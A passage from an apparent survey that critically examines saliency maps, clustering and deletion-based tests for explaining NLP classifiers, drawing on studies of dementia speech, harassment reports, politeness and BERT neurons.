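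The groups still differ when the data are restricted to one task and one transcript per person. In *A Tale of Two Perplexities*, Cohen and Pakhomov (2020) point out that the patients averaged 71.4 years of age and 12.1 years of education, while the controls averaged 63 years of age and 14.3 years of education. They consider it unclear whether accurate classifiers detect dementia or differences such as these.

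### "Did I say elephant?"

Karlekar and colleagues describe three kinds of cluster that match known signs of Alzheimer's disease: short answers such as "okay" and "fine", repeated requests for clarification, and utterances that begin with interjections such as "oh" or "well". They interpret the requests for clarification, such as "Did I say facts?", "Did I get any?" and "Did I say elephant?", as signs of confusion about the task.

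At least two of the examples, the ones with "elephant" and "facts", most likely come from the word-fluency task, though Karlekar and colleagues don't give the task for each example. TalkBank's list of prompts for this task includes animals and things that begin with the letter F, which would explain both words. A drawing of a kitchen gives a speaker little reason to mention an elephant. Repeated names usually don't count in the animal test, so a participant who is unsure whether they have already said "elephant" has a good reason to ask.

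The cluster therefore most likely reflects the task. It may also reflect the illness, since people with memory problems could be more likely to lose track of what they have said. The corpus can't be used to check this because it has no fluency transcripts from healthy people. The network might well label a healthy person who asked "Did I say elephant?" as having dementia. To find out whether the question is a sign of dementia, researchers would have to compare how often patients and healthy people ask it during the same test.

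The short answers have a different problem, even in the picture task, because they may partly reflect how often the examiner spoke. *Is There Anything Else?* (2025) reports that examiners took an average of 6.1 turns with patients in this task and 3.2 with controls, although patients and controls took about the same number. Karlekar and colleagues split transcripts wherever the examiner interrupted. More interruptions could produce more fragments and more replies such as "okay" and "yes".

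The examiners may have spoken more because patients needed prompting. They took more turns with patients who scored lower on a cognitive test, so the fragments could be an indirect sign of the illness. But this depends on how examiners conduct the test. In a similar study in Wisconsin, the examiners took about 0.8 turns with either group. The labels in that study came from a fluency test instead of a clinical diagnosis, so the patients may have been less impaired.

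### Grammar and filler words

The picture task allows the fairest comparison between patient and control clusters. In one cluster of patient utterances, nouns made up 20% of the tags and determiners 14%, with adjectives and adverbs the next most common. In three control clusters, nouns made up 13% to 15% and determiners 13%, with participles next.

The larger share of nouns among patients is surprising, because Flick and Ostrand (2025) found that patients with lower cognitive scores used fewer nouns and definite articles. They compared patients with one another, so their finding doesn't directly contradict the clusters. A single cluster also may not represent patients' speech in general, so the share of nouns across all the picture descriptions in each group would be better evidence.

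The task affects the clusters even when the diagnosis is the same. In a cluster of patients retelling a story, interjections and nouns each made up 15% of the tags, but interjections were not among the four most common tags in the patients' picture cluster.

In the heat map of a correctly classified patient utterance, "uh", "um" and the opening "and" had the most influence. In a control utterance, "the", "that" and "is" stood out, while "uh" did not. Karlekar and colleagues conclude that most controls use fewer filler words. Counting "uh" and "um" in the picture descriptions would establish whether this is true, but a heat map of one utterance can't, because it doesn't measure how often a group uses a word. The control's heat map shows only that the network's score was less sensitive to "uh" in that utterance, possibly because of the words around it.

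Karlekar and colleagues also show a patient utterance that the network misclassified. They attribute the error to the utterance's length and many determiners, which they associate with healthy speech. But a heat map does not measure the effect of length. Determiners were also about equally common in the patient and control clusters from the picture task, so a difference in frequency does not explain why the network would associate them with controls.

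### Harassment reports

Karlekar and Bansal used 9,892 reports from SafeCity, an online forum where people describe sexual harassment and tag its form. They trained a separate network for each of the three most common tags, and accuracy was 81.6% for commenting, 84.1% for ogling (staring) and 86.5% for groping. Another network that predicted all three tags at once got 82.5% of the individual tags right, and all three right for 62.0% of the reports.

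Karlekar and Bansal don't report how common each tag was, so readers can't compare these results with a classifier that always gives the more frequent answer. Such a classifier would be right at least half the time, which is better than two of the simpler classifiers did on commenting (42.2% and 46.8%). The best of the simpler classifiers is a more useful standard. The networks beat it by about 16 percentage points on commenting and groping but only 5 on ogling.

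Part of this accuracy may come from texts that name the category. For example, Karlekar and Bansal use LIME to explain the network's correct prediction of ogling for the text "touching/groping, commenting, ogling, sexual invites". LIME gave the highest scores to "ogling", "sexual" and "commenting", which Karlekar and Bansal take as support for the idea that ogling and commenting often occur together. But the text is a list of categories and does not describe an incident. The tags are better evidence, because ogling together with commenting was more common in them than ogling alone.

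The word "commenting" also had the most influence in two correctly classified reports of commenting. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) later used the same reports in *Uncover Sexual Harassment Patterns from Personal Stories by Joint Key Element Extraction* and noted that some consist entirely or partly of words for several forms of harassment. If many reports are like this, the accuracy overstates how well the networks would classify an ordinary description. An analyst could check this by measuring accuracy separately on reports that don't contain the category names.

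Another heat map shows a report that the network wrongly classified as commenting. The word "body" had the most influence, followed by "language". The report used "language" in the phrases "body language" and "vague language", neither of which referred to sexual remarks. Karlekar and Bansal suggest that the network associates "language" with commenting, a plausible error that a developer might not have thought to look for.

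If replacing "body language" with "gestures" changed the prediction, that would support the explanation. But the explanation does not account for why "body" scored higher. The network may have learned that comments are often about someone's body, so both words could contribute to the error. Changing one word at a time would help separate their effects.

### From word scores to claims about harassment

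Karlekar and Bansal also conclude from one heat map, in which the word "lighting" influenced the prediction, that harassment often happens in poorly lit places. The heat map only shows that the network was sensitive to this word in one report. An analyst would have to count the reports that mention poor lighting to find out how common they are. Even a high count would not establish that poor lighting increases the risk, because the forum doesn't record how many people pass through dark or well-lit places without being harassed.

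One cluster contained reports about a road, a highway and a railway station, all at night. Karlekar and Bansal suggest using such clusters to map unsafe areas. But in the quoted parts, people call these places unsafe or scary and don't describe an incident. A map based on them would show where people are afraid, which may not be where harassment is most common.

The claim about repeat offenders goes furthest beyond the data. Karlekar and Bansal found a cluster of reports about fathers, stepfathers and brothers. They presume that names would form clusters too, so that reports about the same man would appear together. They could not test this because the dataset had no identifying information.

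There is also little reason to expect it, because the network is trained to distinguish, for example, reports of groping from other reports, and a name that occurs in two or three reports hardly helps with that. Reports about two men with the same name could also end up in one cluster, which would be a serious error in the unofficial register of offenders that Karlekar and Bansal propose.

Liu and colleagues had two trained annotators read all 9,892 reports and record the harasser's age group and relationship to the victim, whether there were one or several harassers, the type of place and the time of day. A third annotator settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa for the first two annotators was between 0.71 and 0.91, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

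| Pattern in the 2018 study | Result of the 2019 annotation |
|---|---|
| Groups of men or boys make comments | Commenting was more common with several harassers |
| Groping happens on crowded buses | Groping was most common on public transport |
| Places are dangerous at night | More incidents happened at night than by day |
| Fathers and brothers are offenders | Among identified types, conductors and drivers were most common, followed by friends and relatives |
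| Poor lighting is often present | No label for lighting |
| Reports about one offender form a cluster | No label for individual offenders |

The annotation supports several of the patterns and also shows their relative frequency. Drivers and conductors were more common offenders than relatives, although the published clusters might suggest that relatives are the most common known offenders. The annotation also revealed relationships that the clusters did not. For example, young harassers often acted in groups on the street, while adults more often acted alone and on public transport.

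These results are also limited because many reports don't mention a time or place, and people who post on the forum may not be representative of everyone who experiences harassment. Annotators could count only the categories that Liu and colleagues had chosen in advance. Clustering can suggest categories to add, such as lighting, and annotators can then count how often they occur, but neither step would show that the classifier uses those details.

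### Why rediscovering known patterns is weak evidence

Aubakirova and Bansal write that their network "automatically" rediscovers politeness strategies, and Karlekar and colleagues write that their clusters "corroborated previous studies". A match with earlier research is weaker evidence if a reader would probably have found one anyway, which can happen when there are many units to examine and the reader chooses the examples.

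Suppose that 5% of requests express thanks, and that someone draws ten requests at random for each of the 225 units in the politeness network, ignoring the activations. Any one list has about a 1.2% chance of containing at least three expressions of thanks, but the chance that at least one of the 225 lists does is 93%. The same holds for any other strategy that is equally common. A reader checking the lists against known politeness strategies would therefore find convincing matches for most of them, even though the requests were drawn at random.

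The real lists are not random, and some units very likely do respond to thanks. But Aubakirova and Bansal quote only a few examples for each strategy, and a reader could have found similar examples in random lists. A more informative report would compare the share of a unit's top requests that express thanks with the share in the whole dataset. Readers would also need to know how many units matched no strategy.

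Even if the requests that activate a unit most all express thanks, the unit might have no effect on the prediction, because a network can represent a pattern without using it. The unit might also respond to thanks only because the pre-trained embeddings of such phrases were already similar. To check for these possibilities, an analyst needs control tests, such as changing the activations or comparing the clusters with those of an untrained network.

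A result that doesn't match expectations is also easy to explain afterwards. In a request with "could you", "please" and "help", Aubakirova and Bansal expected the first two to matter because they are known markers of politeness, but "help" had the most influence. They suggest that asking for help reduces social distance. This may be right, but if "please" had scored highest, that result would have counted as agreement with the theory. A prediction made before looking at the heat maps, such as that "please" will have the highest score in most of the polite requests that contain it, could turn out to be wrong.

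Aubakirova and Bansal tested indefinite pronouns and punctuation on new requests because no earlier study had listed these patterns. The gain was small, but the test provided better evidence than another match with the theory. Familiar patterns may need such a check just as much. "Did I say elephant?" seemed to fit earlier research, which had found that Alzheimer's patients repeatedly ask for clarification. Comparing the pattern with that research could not show that the corpus contained word-fluency transcripts from patients only.

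## Testing whether the highlighted words were used

A heat map is hard to check because nobody knows in advance which words a trained classifier relies on. Bastings and colleagues therefore planted words in the training data according to a rule, confirmed that the classifier had learned the rule, and counted how often each explanation method gave those words the highest scores.

### Planting a shortcut

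They used single sentences from movie reviews (the SST2 dataset, about 20 tokens each), full movie reviews (IMDB, about ten times as long) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. For the simplest rule, they picked texts at random, inserted the token "#0" or "#1" somewhere in each and set the label to 0 or 1 to match, regardless of the rest of the text. Neither token occurs in the original data, so the rule holds for every text that contains one. The altered texts made each dataset 20% larger.

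Two harder rules involve a pair of tokens. In the "token in context" rule, "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special token is present. In the "ordered pair" rule, the text contains both "#0" and "#1", and whichever comes first determines the label. Bastings and colleagues also inserted one token of the pair into some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that a single token doesn't predict the label. They cite studies showing that classifiers learn similar rules from real data. BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", although a "3" alone doesn't make a review negative.

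To confirm that the classifiers use the planted rule, they were tested on texts that all contain the shortcut. Every classifier trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% of these right. Classifiers trained only on the original data got 50%, which is chance level, so nothing else in the texts let them predict the label. On ordinary texts, the planted rule lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

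The original text sometimes agrees with the planted label. If a positive review gets the positive token, a method that ranks "wonderful" first may not be wrong. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test with texts in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar.

They scored each method by precision at k and mean rank. Precision at k is the share of the planted tokens that appear among the k highest-scoring tokens, where k is the number of planted tokens. Mean rank is how far down the list one has to go, on average, to find all of them. Suppose a text has two planted tokens. If a method ranks them first and third, its precision at 2 is 0.5 and its rank is 3. If it ranks them first and fortieth, its precision is still 0.5 but its rank is 40.

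### How the methods scored

The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the three datasets. LIME used 3,000 samples and replaced words with the unknown-word token.

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 |
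| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

On BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient scored 0.99 or more in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and rule. Its lowest score was 0.87, for the token-in-context rule in the long IMDB reviews. The mean of the same gradient never scored above 0.46, so the method of reducing 768 derivatives to one number mattered more than the choice between gradients and LIME.

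On the LSTM, the norm scored close to 0.5 for all the two-token rules, which suggests that it usually found one of the two tokens and missed the other. In the IMDB reviews, an analyst would have had to read 22 words down the list on average to find both tokens of the context rule, and about 50 for the ordered pair. Gradient times input found the single token every time on the LSTM but did much worse on BERT. Testing only one architecture or only one-word shortcuts would therefore have led to the wrong choice of method for other cases.

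LIME performed most consistently across the two architectures, but it needed enough samples. With only 100, its precision on BERT fell as low as 0.44. It also did worse on average when it erased words than when it replaced them with a special token. For BERT, the unknown-word token mostly worked better than the mask token, possibly because only the unknown-word token appeared in its fine-tuning data.

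On BERT, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine settings, although they should have an advantage where gradients saturate. Using the mask token as the baseline and explaining the logit raised their precision to 0.47–0.99, still well below that of the gradient norm. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

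These results come from one trained model per setting, so a gap of a few hundredths may be due to chance. The gap between the norm and the mean on BERT is far too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

### Right word, wrong sign

For the single-token rule in IMDB, the mean of the logit's gradient seems to have done so badly because it usually ranked the planted token either at the very top or near the very bottom. It ranked the token first in 41% of reviews, but the token's average rank was 132, so its rank must have averaged about 223 in the other 59%. The reviews have roughly 200 tokens, and somewhat more after BERT splits words into pieces.

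One would expect this if the planted token had by far the largest derivatives but their average was as likely to be negative as positive. Gradient times input on BERT has the same pattern. It ranked the token first in 59% of these reviews, but the token's mean rank was 106, which implies an average rank of about 257 in the rest. Both methods seem to have singled out the right token but often given it the wrong sign. An analyst who looked at both ends of the list, or sorted by absolute value, would probably have found it much more often.

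The L2 norm avoids the problem because it has no sign, though other researchers had considered that a weakness. According to Bastings and colleagues, Pezeshkpour and colleagues chose the mean for this reason and found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

The sign problem doesn't explain why the norm did poorly on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections. These add each layer's input to its output, which gives the gradient a direct path back to the embeddings. They did not test this explanation, for instance by adding residual connections to an LSTM.

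The studies of politeness, dementia and harassment used CNNs and LSTMs, so the excellent BERT scores are weak evidence that their heat maps are accurate. The LSTM results are a reason to be cautious about heat maps of absolute gradients. If the network relied on a combination of two words, the map may have shown only one. Bastings and colleagues didn't test a CNN or a mixture of convolutional and LSTM layers like the one in the dementia study.

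### Removing the highlighted words

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, tested explanation methods on a CNN, an LSTM and BERT. They masked the 10% of tokens that each method scored highest, then the top 20%, and so on up to 100%, and measured how much the classifier's performance fell at each stage. Performance should fall early if a method gives its highest scores to the words the classifier used.

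Atanasova and colleagues tested the classifiers on movie reviews, tweets and pairs of sentences in which one may follow from or contradict the other. Gradient-based methods did best on the masking test. For seven of nine explanation methods, the scores were highest on the CNN, and they attribute this to its simple structure. These results are encouraging for the politeness study's heat maps, though none of the three tasks involved politeness.

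Atanasova and colleagues also measured four other properties, including agreement with words that people had marked as important and how well the scores predicted the classifier's confidence. On the average of all five properties, a gradient-based method ranked first or second in all nine combinations of task and architecture, and LIME ranked first in two.

Their results also support the sign explanation. They multiplied the gradient and the embedding entry by entry, then either averaged the products or took their L2 norm. The average is the dot product divided by the number of dimensions, so it ranks words exactly as gradient times input does. On BERT, the mean score over the five properties was between 0.31 and 0.43 for the averaging version and between 0.68 and 0.80 for the L2 version. The averaging version's lower scores more likely come from positive and negative products cancelling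 out than from what Atanasova and colleagues believe, which is that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between words. Dividing every word's total by the same number can't change the ranking.

For the plain gradient, however, the mean did almost as well as the norm on BERT (0.77 against 0.78 on the sentence pairs), although it had failed in the planted-shortcut test. This would make sense if the software took absolute values before averaging, which would make the mean a rescaled L1 norm. Readers of such comparisons therefore need to check the code as well as the method's name.

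### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The ERASER benchmark, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020, made two deletion measures popular. Let p be the classifier's probability for its original prediction:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top words alone)

Suppose a classifier gives "could you please help?" an 82% probability of being polite. If the probability falls to 55% without "please" and to 78% with only "please", comprehensiveness is 0.27 and sufficiency is 0.04. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, though some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.

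Both measures can be misleading when a text contains more evidence than the classifier needs. In the review with both "wonderful" and "superb", for example, comprehensiveness is zero if the analyst deletes only one of them. Masking larger and larger shares of the text, as Atanasova and colleagues did, reduces this problem because it eventually removes the other word too.

Deletion measures also share LIME's problem with broken sentences, as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) explains. If the probability falls after an analyst deletes "please", the classifier may have relied on the word, or it may be responding erratically to the gap left in the sentence. Deleting the same number of random words gives a useful comparison, but it doesn't fully separate the two causes, because some deletions damage a sentence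 more than others. Removing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, for example, while removing "very" barely changes it.

Researchers can also retrain the classifier on texts without the top words, so that it adapts to the gaps. Bastings and colleagues cite work by Madsen and colleagues, who did this repeatedly with LSTMs and found that how well explanation methods performed depended on the task. But the retrained classifier may learn to use words that the original ignored, and its accuracy would then stay high even if the explanation of the original was correct.

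Deletion scores depend as much on the classifier as on the explanation method. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) fine-tuned LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, on European Court of Human Rights judgments, adding a training penalty meant to reduce stereotypes. The classifier's performance did not change, but the sufficiency of its SHAP explanations worsened in all five training runs and at all three thresholds. A penalty built from randomly shuffled word pairs had the same effect.

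SHAP itself did not change. The penalised classifier may have relied on more words, so that the top few no longer reproduced the prediction, or it may have become more sensitive to missing text. A company that compared two classifiers by the sufficiency of their explanations could therefore mistake a property of the classifier for a flaw in the explanation.

### Why the recommendations differ

Many of the contradictory recommendations come from tests that measure different properties of an explanation. Bastings and colleagues list earlier evaluations that reached different recommendations by comparing word scores with human reasoning, changes in probability, gradient information or the output of a simpler substitute model. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, put ten faithfulness measures into a common notation and note that they often give conflicting results.

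In Ding and Koehn's preliminary tests on language models, the gradient norm did much worse than gradient times input, the reverse of the BERT result. Their main test checks whether a noun that agrees with the predicted verb scores higher than one that doesn't. When a model predicts a singular verb after "the consultant that loves the parents", "consultant" should score higher than "parents". As in their "U.S. companies" example, a method needs signed scores to tell the two nouns apart. The planted-shortcut test only requires a method to find influential tokens, and an unreliable sign makes it worse at that.

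Ding and Koehn also found large differences between architectures. On a set of sentences like this one, where random scores would pass half the time, gradient times input passed 30% of the time for an LSTM and 72% for a transformer. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from many copies of the input with random noise added to the embeddings, passed 95% and 90% of the time, respectively, and integrated gradients passed 89% and 85%. As Ding and Koehn acknowledge, these figures measure plausibility, because the test is based on the assumption that the model relies on grammar as a person would.

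The faithfulness test replaced words in ways that shouldn't affect how the model reaches its prediction. For example, in "the nun bought the son a gift because", "woman" can replace "nun" and "boy" can replace "son" without changing anyone's gender. The scores should stay nearly the same. This avoids broken sentences, but it assumes that the model treats the two versions alike. If the model had learned something special about nuns, a faithful method would fail the test.

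Some tests also favour methods that work the same way as the test. Atanasova and colleagues found that LIME and two other methods that alter the input best predicted the classifier's confidence. They had expected this, because these methods calculate their scores from changes in confidence. A masking test may likewise favour a method that masks words.

Atanasova and colleagues found that models with high scores on the masking test did not necessarily agree well with people, and vice versa, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging faithfulness by agreement with human annotators. Agreement also depends on the length of the highlights. Mihaila and colleagues note that gradients tend to highlight single words such as "bad", whereas methods that rewrite text fluently spread importance over whole phrases. If annotators were asked for short highlights, comparing against them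 would therefore favour gradients, whatever the classifier does.

The best test depends on what the analyst wants from the explanation. For example, a developer who suspects a certain kind of shortcut can plant one in the training data and see which method reveals it.

### Input reduction

Input reduction, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2018, removes the least important words first, whereas masking tests start with the most important. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure as repeatedly deleting the lowest-scoring token until the prediction changes. The last version of the text that still gets the original prediction should contain the words that matter most.

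If the classifier and the explanation both work as people hope, "could you please help me with this page?" might shrink to "could please". In a failure, the remaining words make no sense as a reason, such as "this ?", but the classifier still labels them polite with high confidence. According to Atanasova and colleagues, Feng and colleagues found that models often stay confident after losing most of the input, even when the remaining words look nonsensical to people.

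Such a remainder has at least two possible causes. The classifier may use "this" and the question mark as cues for politeness, or it may be confident about almost any short fragment. An analyst can tell these apart by feeding the classifier other fragments of the same length. If it also confidently labels "page me" as polite, the words in the original remainder have no special role in its prediction.

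The analyst should also check which label the classifier gives an empty text. Texts with that label can sometimes lose every word without the prediction changing. A short remainder is therefore more informative for the other class, because the remaining words must at least outweigh the classifier's default.

### Randomising the weights

A saliency method can also produce sensible-looking maps that have little to do with what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check for this in 2018 for image classifiers. The analyst replaces the trained weights with random numbers, computes the scores again and compares the two maps. The randomised network has learned nothing, so its map should look different. If "please" and "thanks" still stand out, the method is responding to something other than the learned weights, such as the text itself.

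For text classifiers, the analyst has to decide whether to randomise the embeddings as well as the later layers. With gradient times input, a word whose embedding has a very large norm could keep a high score however the later layers change. Randomising the later layers first and the embeddings afterwards shows how much of the saliency map depends on each.

A method that fails this check is unsuitable for explaining what the classifier has learned. Passing proves much less, because a method that assigned new random scores every time would also produce a different map after randomisation, and so would one that found the right words but gave them the wrong signs.

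Atanasova and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones that had random weights. When they averaged the gradient values for each word, the trained networks' explanations agreed with human-marked words about as much as the untrained networks' did, or less. They also tested whether networks that process a text similarly get similar explanations. They trained several copies of each architecture from different random starting points, added untrained copies, and compared differences in activations with differences in word scores. LIME and the gradient-based methods often did well, but no method was best everywhere. For the LSTM, removing one word at a time gave the most consistent explanations on all three tasks.

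None of these checks protects against deliberate deception. Wang and colleagues showed that a developer can alter a network so that its gradients are misleading while its predictions stay almost the same.

### Whether the highlights help people

A faithful ranking may still be of little practical use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal, from faithfulness and plausibility. One way to measure utility is to ask people to predict a classifier's output with and without explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested LIME and four other methods this way and found clear evidence of a benefit in only a few cases. LIME helped people predict the output of classifiers for tabular data, but there was no comparable evidence for text.

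Finding a shortcut is harder still when the user doesn't know what to look for. After experiments with image classifiers, Adebayo and colleagues warned in 2022 that explanations may be ineffective for detecting a spurious correlation that the user doesn't already suspect. The planted-shortcut test doesn't measure this difficulty, because a researcher who has inserted "#0" knows that it should rank first, and anyone would notice such an odd token at the top of a list. Bastings and colleagues themselves doubt that a person could work out even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted texts.

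A more natural shortcut can be influential and easy to overlook. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify movie reviews after inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. The altered reviews made up 0.3% of the training data. Accuracy on positive test reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the name of the actor added to negative training reviews. Accuracy on negative test reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the other actor's name. When 1% of the training data had such names, the classifier misclassified every review whose inserted name contradicted its sentiment.

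A highlighted actor's name looks suspicious only when it has a high score in many reviews with different opinions of the actor. In a single review, the highlighting might seem reasonable, because reviewers do praise and criticise actors. Once the pattern appears, the analyst can replace the name with a neutral one and see whether the predictions change. The replacement leaves the sentence intact, which avoids the main problem with deletion.

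### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model that classifies text by generating a label may not have a separate output for each class. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) describes how to compute saliency in this case. The prompt asks the model for a single token, such as "0" or "1", and the analyst traces the chosen token's logit back to the prompt's embeddings. The paper uses integrated gradients, but a plain gradient also works.

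The logit of one label token can be misleading, because a word can raise the logits of both labels without affecting the choice between them. Eshuijs and colleagues used the difference between the two label tokens' logits to study their GPT-2 classifier. The instructions and list of labels in the prompt also get scores. An analyst who normalises the scores has to decide whether to include these tokens, because including a high score for "Classify" would make every word of the review look less important.

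Huang and Chan tested gradient-based and other methods on Llama and Mistral models with about eight and seven billion parameters, on both classification and open-ended generation. They started from "soft" versions of the deletion measures, which keep each token with a probability equal to its score and set the embeddings of the others to zero. Soft sufficiency compares how far this moves the model's output with how far setting all embeddings to zero moves it. If the distances are 0.2 and 0.8, the soft sufficiency is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75, and higher is better.

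Huang and Chan noticed that this favours methods with high average scores. Suppose method A gives four tokens the scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, while method B gives them 0.81, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04. Both methods rank the tokens identically, but A keeps 2 tokens on average and B only 1.26. A will usually look more sufficient simply because the model receives more of the text.

To solve this, they raise all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same share of tokens on average. If half of the tokens are to be kept, A's scores can stay as they are, but B's have to be raised to the power 0.5, which makes them identical to A's, so the two methods get the same result. Repeating the comparison for different shares shows whether a method concentrates the important evidence in a few tokens or spreads it over many.

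With this correction, no method was consistently best on sufficiency. Huang and Chan's method, which combines gradients with attention, did well on comprehensiveness. They designed both the measure and the method, so an independent comparison would be valuable. The altered inputs also remain unnatural even with the correction, because each sampled input still has some embeddings set entirely to zero, and the training data may not have included such inputs.

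Removing a token takes away its content and also shifts the model's attention to other tokens. Huang and Chan also separate these effects by running two versions of their test. One keeps the attention weights from the original text, so the result mainly reflects the lost content. The other lets the model recompute its attention. Ordinary deletion tests combine both effects, so a token can look important merely because removing it redirects attention.

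The older BERT scores from the planted-shortcut test are still directly useful for BERT classifiers, which researchers still train for tasks such as sorting legal judgments. Bastings and colleagues warn that a different model size or depth could change the results, so the scores may not apply to much larger models. If the L2 norm works on BERT because of residual connections, it should also work on Llama and Mistral, which have them too, but only a test can confirm this.

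An analyst can run the planted-shortcut test on a language model fine-tuned for classification just as they would on BERT. If they only prompt the model, they have no training data in which to plant a rule, but they can put labelled examples that follow the rule in the prompt. As before, they can check that the model classifies nearly all new texts with the shortcut correctly when the examples are present, and performs at chance level when they are missing. A saliency method should then rank the shortcut token above the other tokens in the new text. Tokens in the examples may also rightly get high scores, because the model learned the rule from them.

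## Testing whether a cluster reflects what the model uses

Calling a unit a gratitude detector is a claim about how it responds to any text, but the evidence is usually a list of the examples that activate it most in one corpus. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such interpretations hold when the corpus changes.

### One neuron, three interpretations

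They used four corpora with 624,712 sentences in total: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. They ran every sentence through BERT and recorded the 768 values that the final layer produces for the classification marker. For each neuron they examined, they then listed the ten sentences in a corpus that gave that neuron its highest values.

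The top examples for neuron 221 on Quora included questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Those from the question-answering passages were sentences that open with a date and report an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. Those from the novels were sentences about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list suggests a clear interpretation that the other two contradict.

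To find out how common this is, annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences. Some lists contained the top examples for a neuron. Others contained the top examples for a random direction, which are the sentences with the highest randomly weighted sum of all 768 activations. The rest contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each list without knowing whether its sentences were top examples or random ones.

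| Source of the ten sentences | Lists | Both found a pattern | Neither found one | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators agreed on a pattern in only 14% of the random lists, so they were not simply imagining patterns. But lists for neurons showed patterns no more often than lists for random directions, so a convincing list is no evidence that the neuron itself has a special role.

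Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. The counts for the separate corpora add up to 25, so the 25 items seem to be lists, and the average may come from as few as eight neurons. The experiment shows that interpretations can change with the corpus, but it gives only a rough idea of how often they do.

### Why the interpretation changes

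Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes, one of which is that each corpus covers only a small part of the language. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus with high accuracy from the sentence's activations alone, so the corpora occupy different regions of the activation space. The sentences furthest along a direction in one region therefore may not resemble those furthest along it in another.

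Another cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences at the edge of a corpus in any direction are therefore often neighbours that share a topic. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how much the distances among a direction's top examples overlap with the distances from those examples to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference supports the explanation, but both values are so small that neighbourhoods may be only part of the cause.

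A few unusual sentences also appear in many lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most distant 1% of questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted without these questions.

The remaining cause is the annotators. One found 0.56 patterns per list and another found 1.6, and they knew which corpus each list came from. In the dementia study, both groups gave short replies such as "okay", and a reader who knows the diagnosis might see a symptom in a reply that another reader would find ordinary. When readers name a classifier's clusters, the analyst should therefore hide the class labels and predictions from them and mix in some random sets of texts. The check fails if readers name the random sets as readily as the real clusters, or if the names change when the labels are hidden.

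### Local, dataset-level and global concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a network can represent a concept. A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common from any starting point. If gratitude were global, sentences further along its direction would express more thanks, whether they came from requests, reviews or novels. A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region occupied by one corpus. A local concept is a group of similar sentences, with no direction along which the concept steadily increases.

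Examples from across a neuron's activation range can separate these cases, but the top examples alone can't. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. A steady trend would occur by chance for 1.7% of neuron-token pairs. It occurred for 23% to 30% of pairs within single corpora, and for 1.9% of pairs in all four corpora.

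The 1.9% is good evidence that some neurons follow the same words in all four corpora. If the corpora were independent, chance would produce a steady trend in all four for only about one pair in 13 million. Still, fewer than one in ten of the trends found in one corpus appeared in the other three. The tokens with the most trends were mainly common words such as "can", "is" and "are", unlike the topics people name when they read top examples.

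### Checking a second corpus

These results come from a BERT model that had not been fine-tuned as a classifier. Its original training used the marker's vector for only one classification task, judging whether one passage followed another, so the model made no prediction such as polite or impolite for a neuron to affect. Fine-tuning might make some neurons follow a label consistently across corpora, so the figures of 80% and 2.5 may not apply to a politeness classifier. However, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange requests could also occupy different regions in such a classifier, which would cause the same problem.

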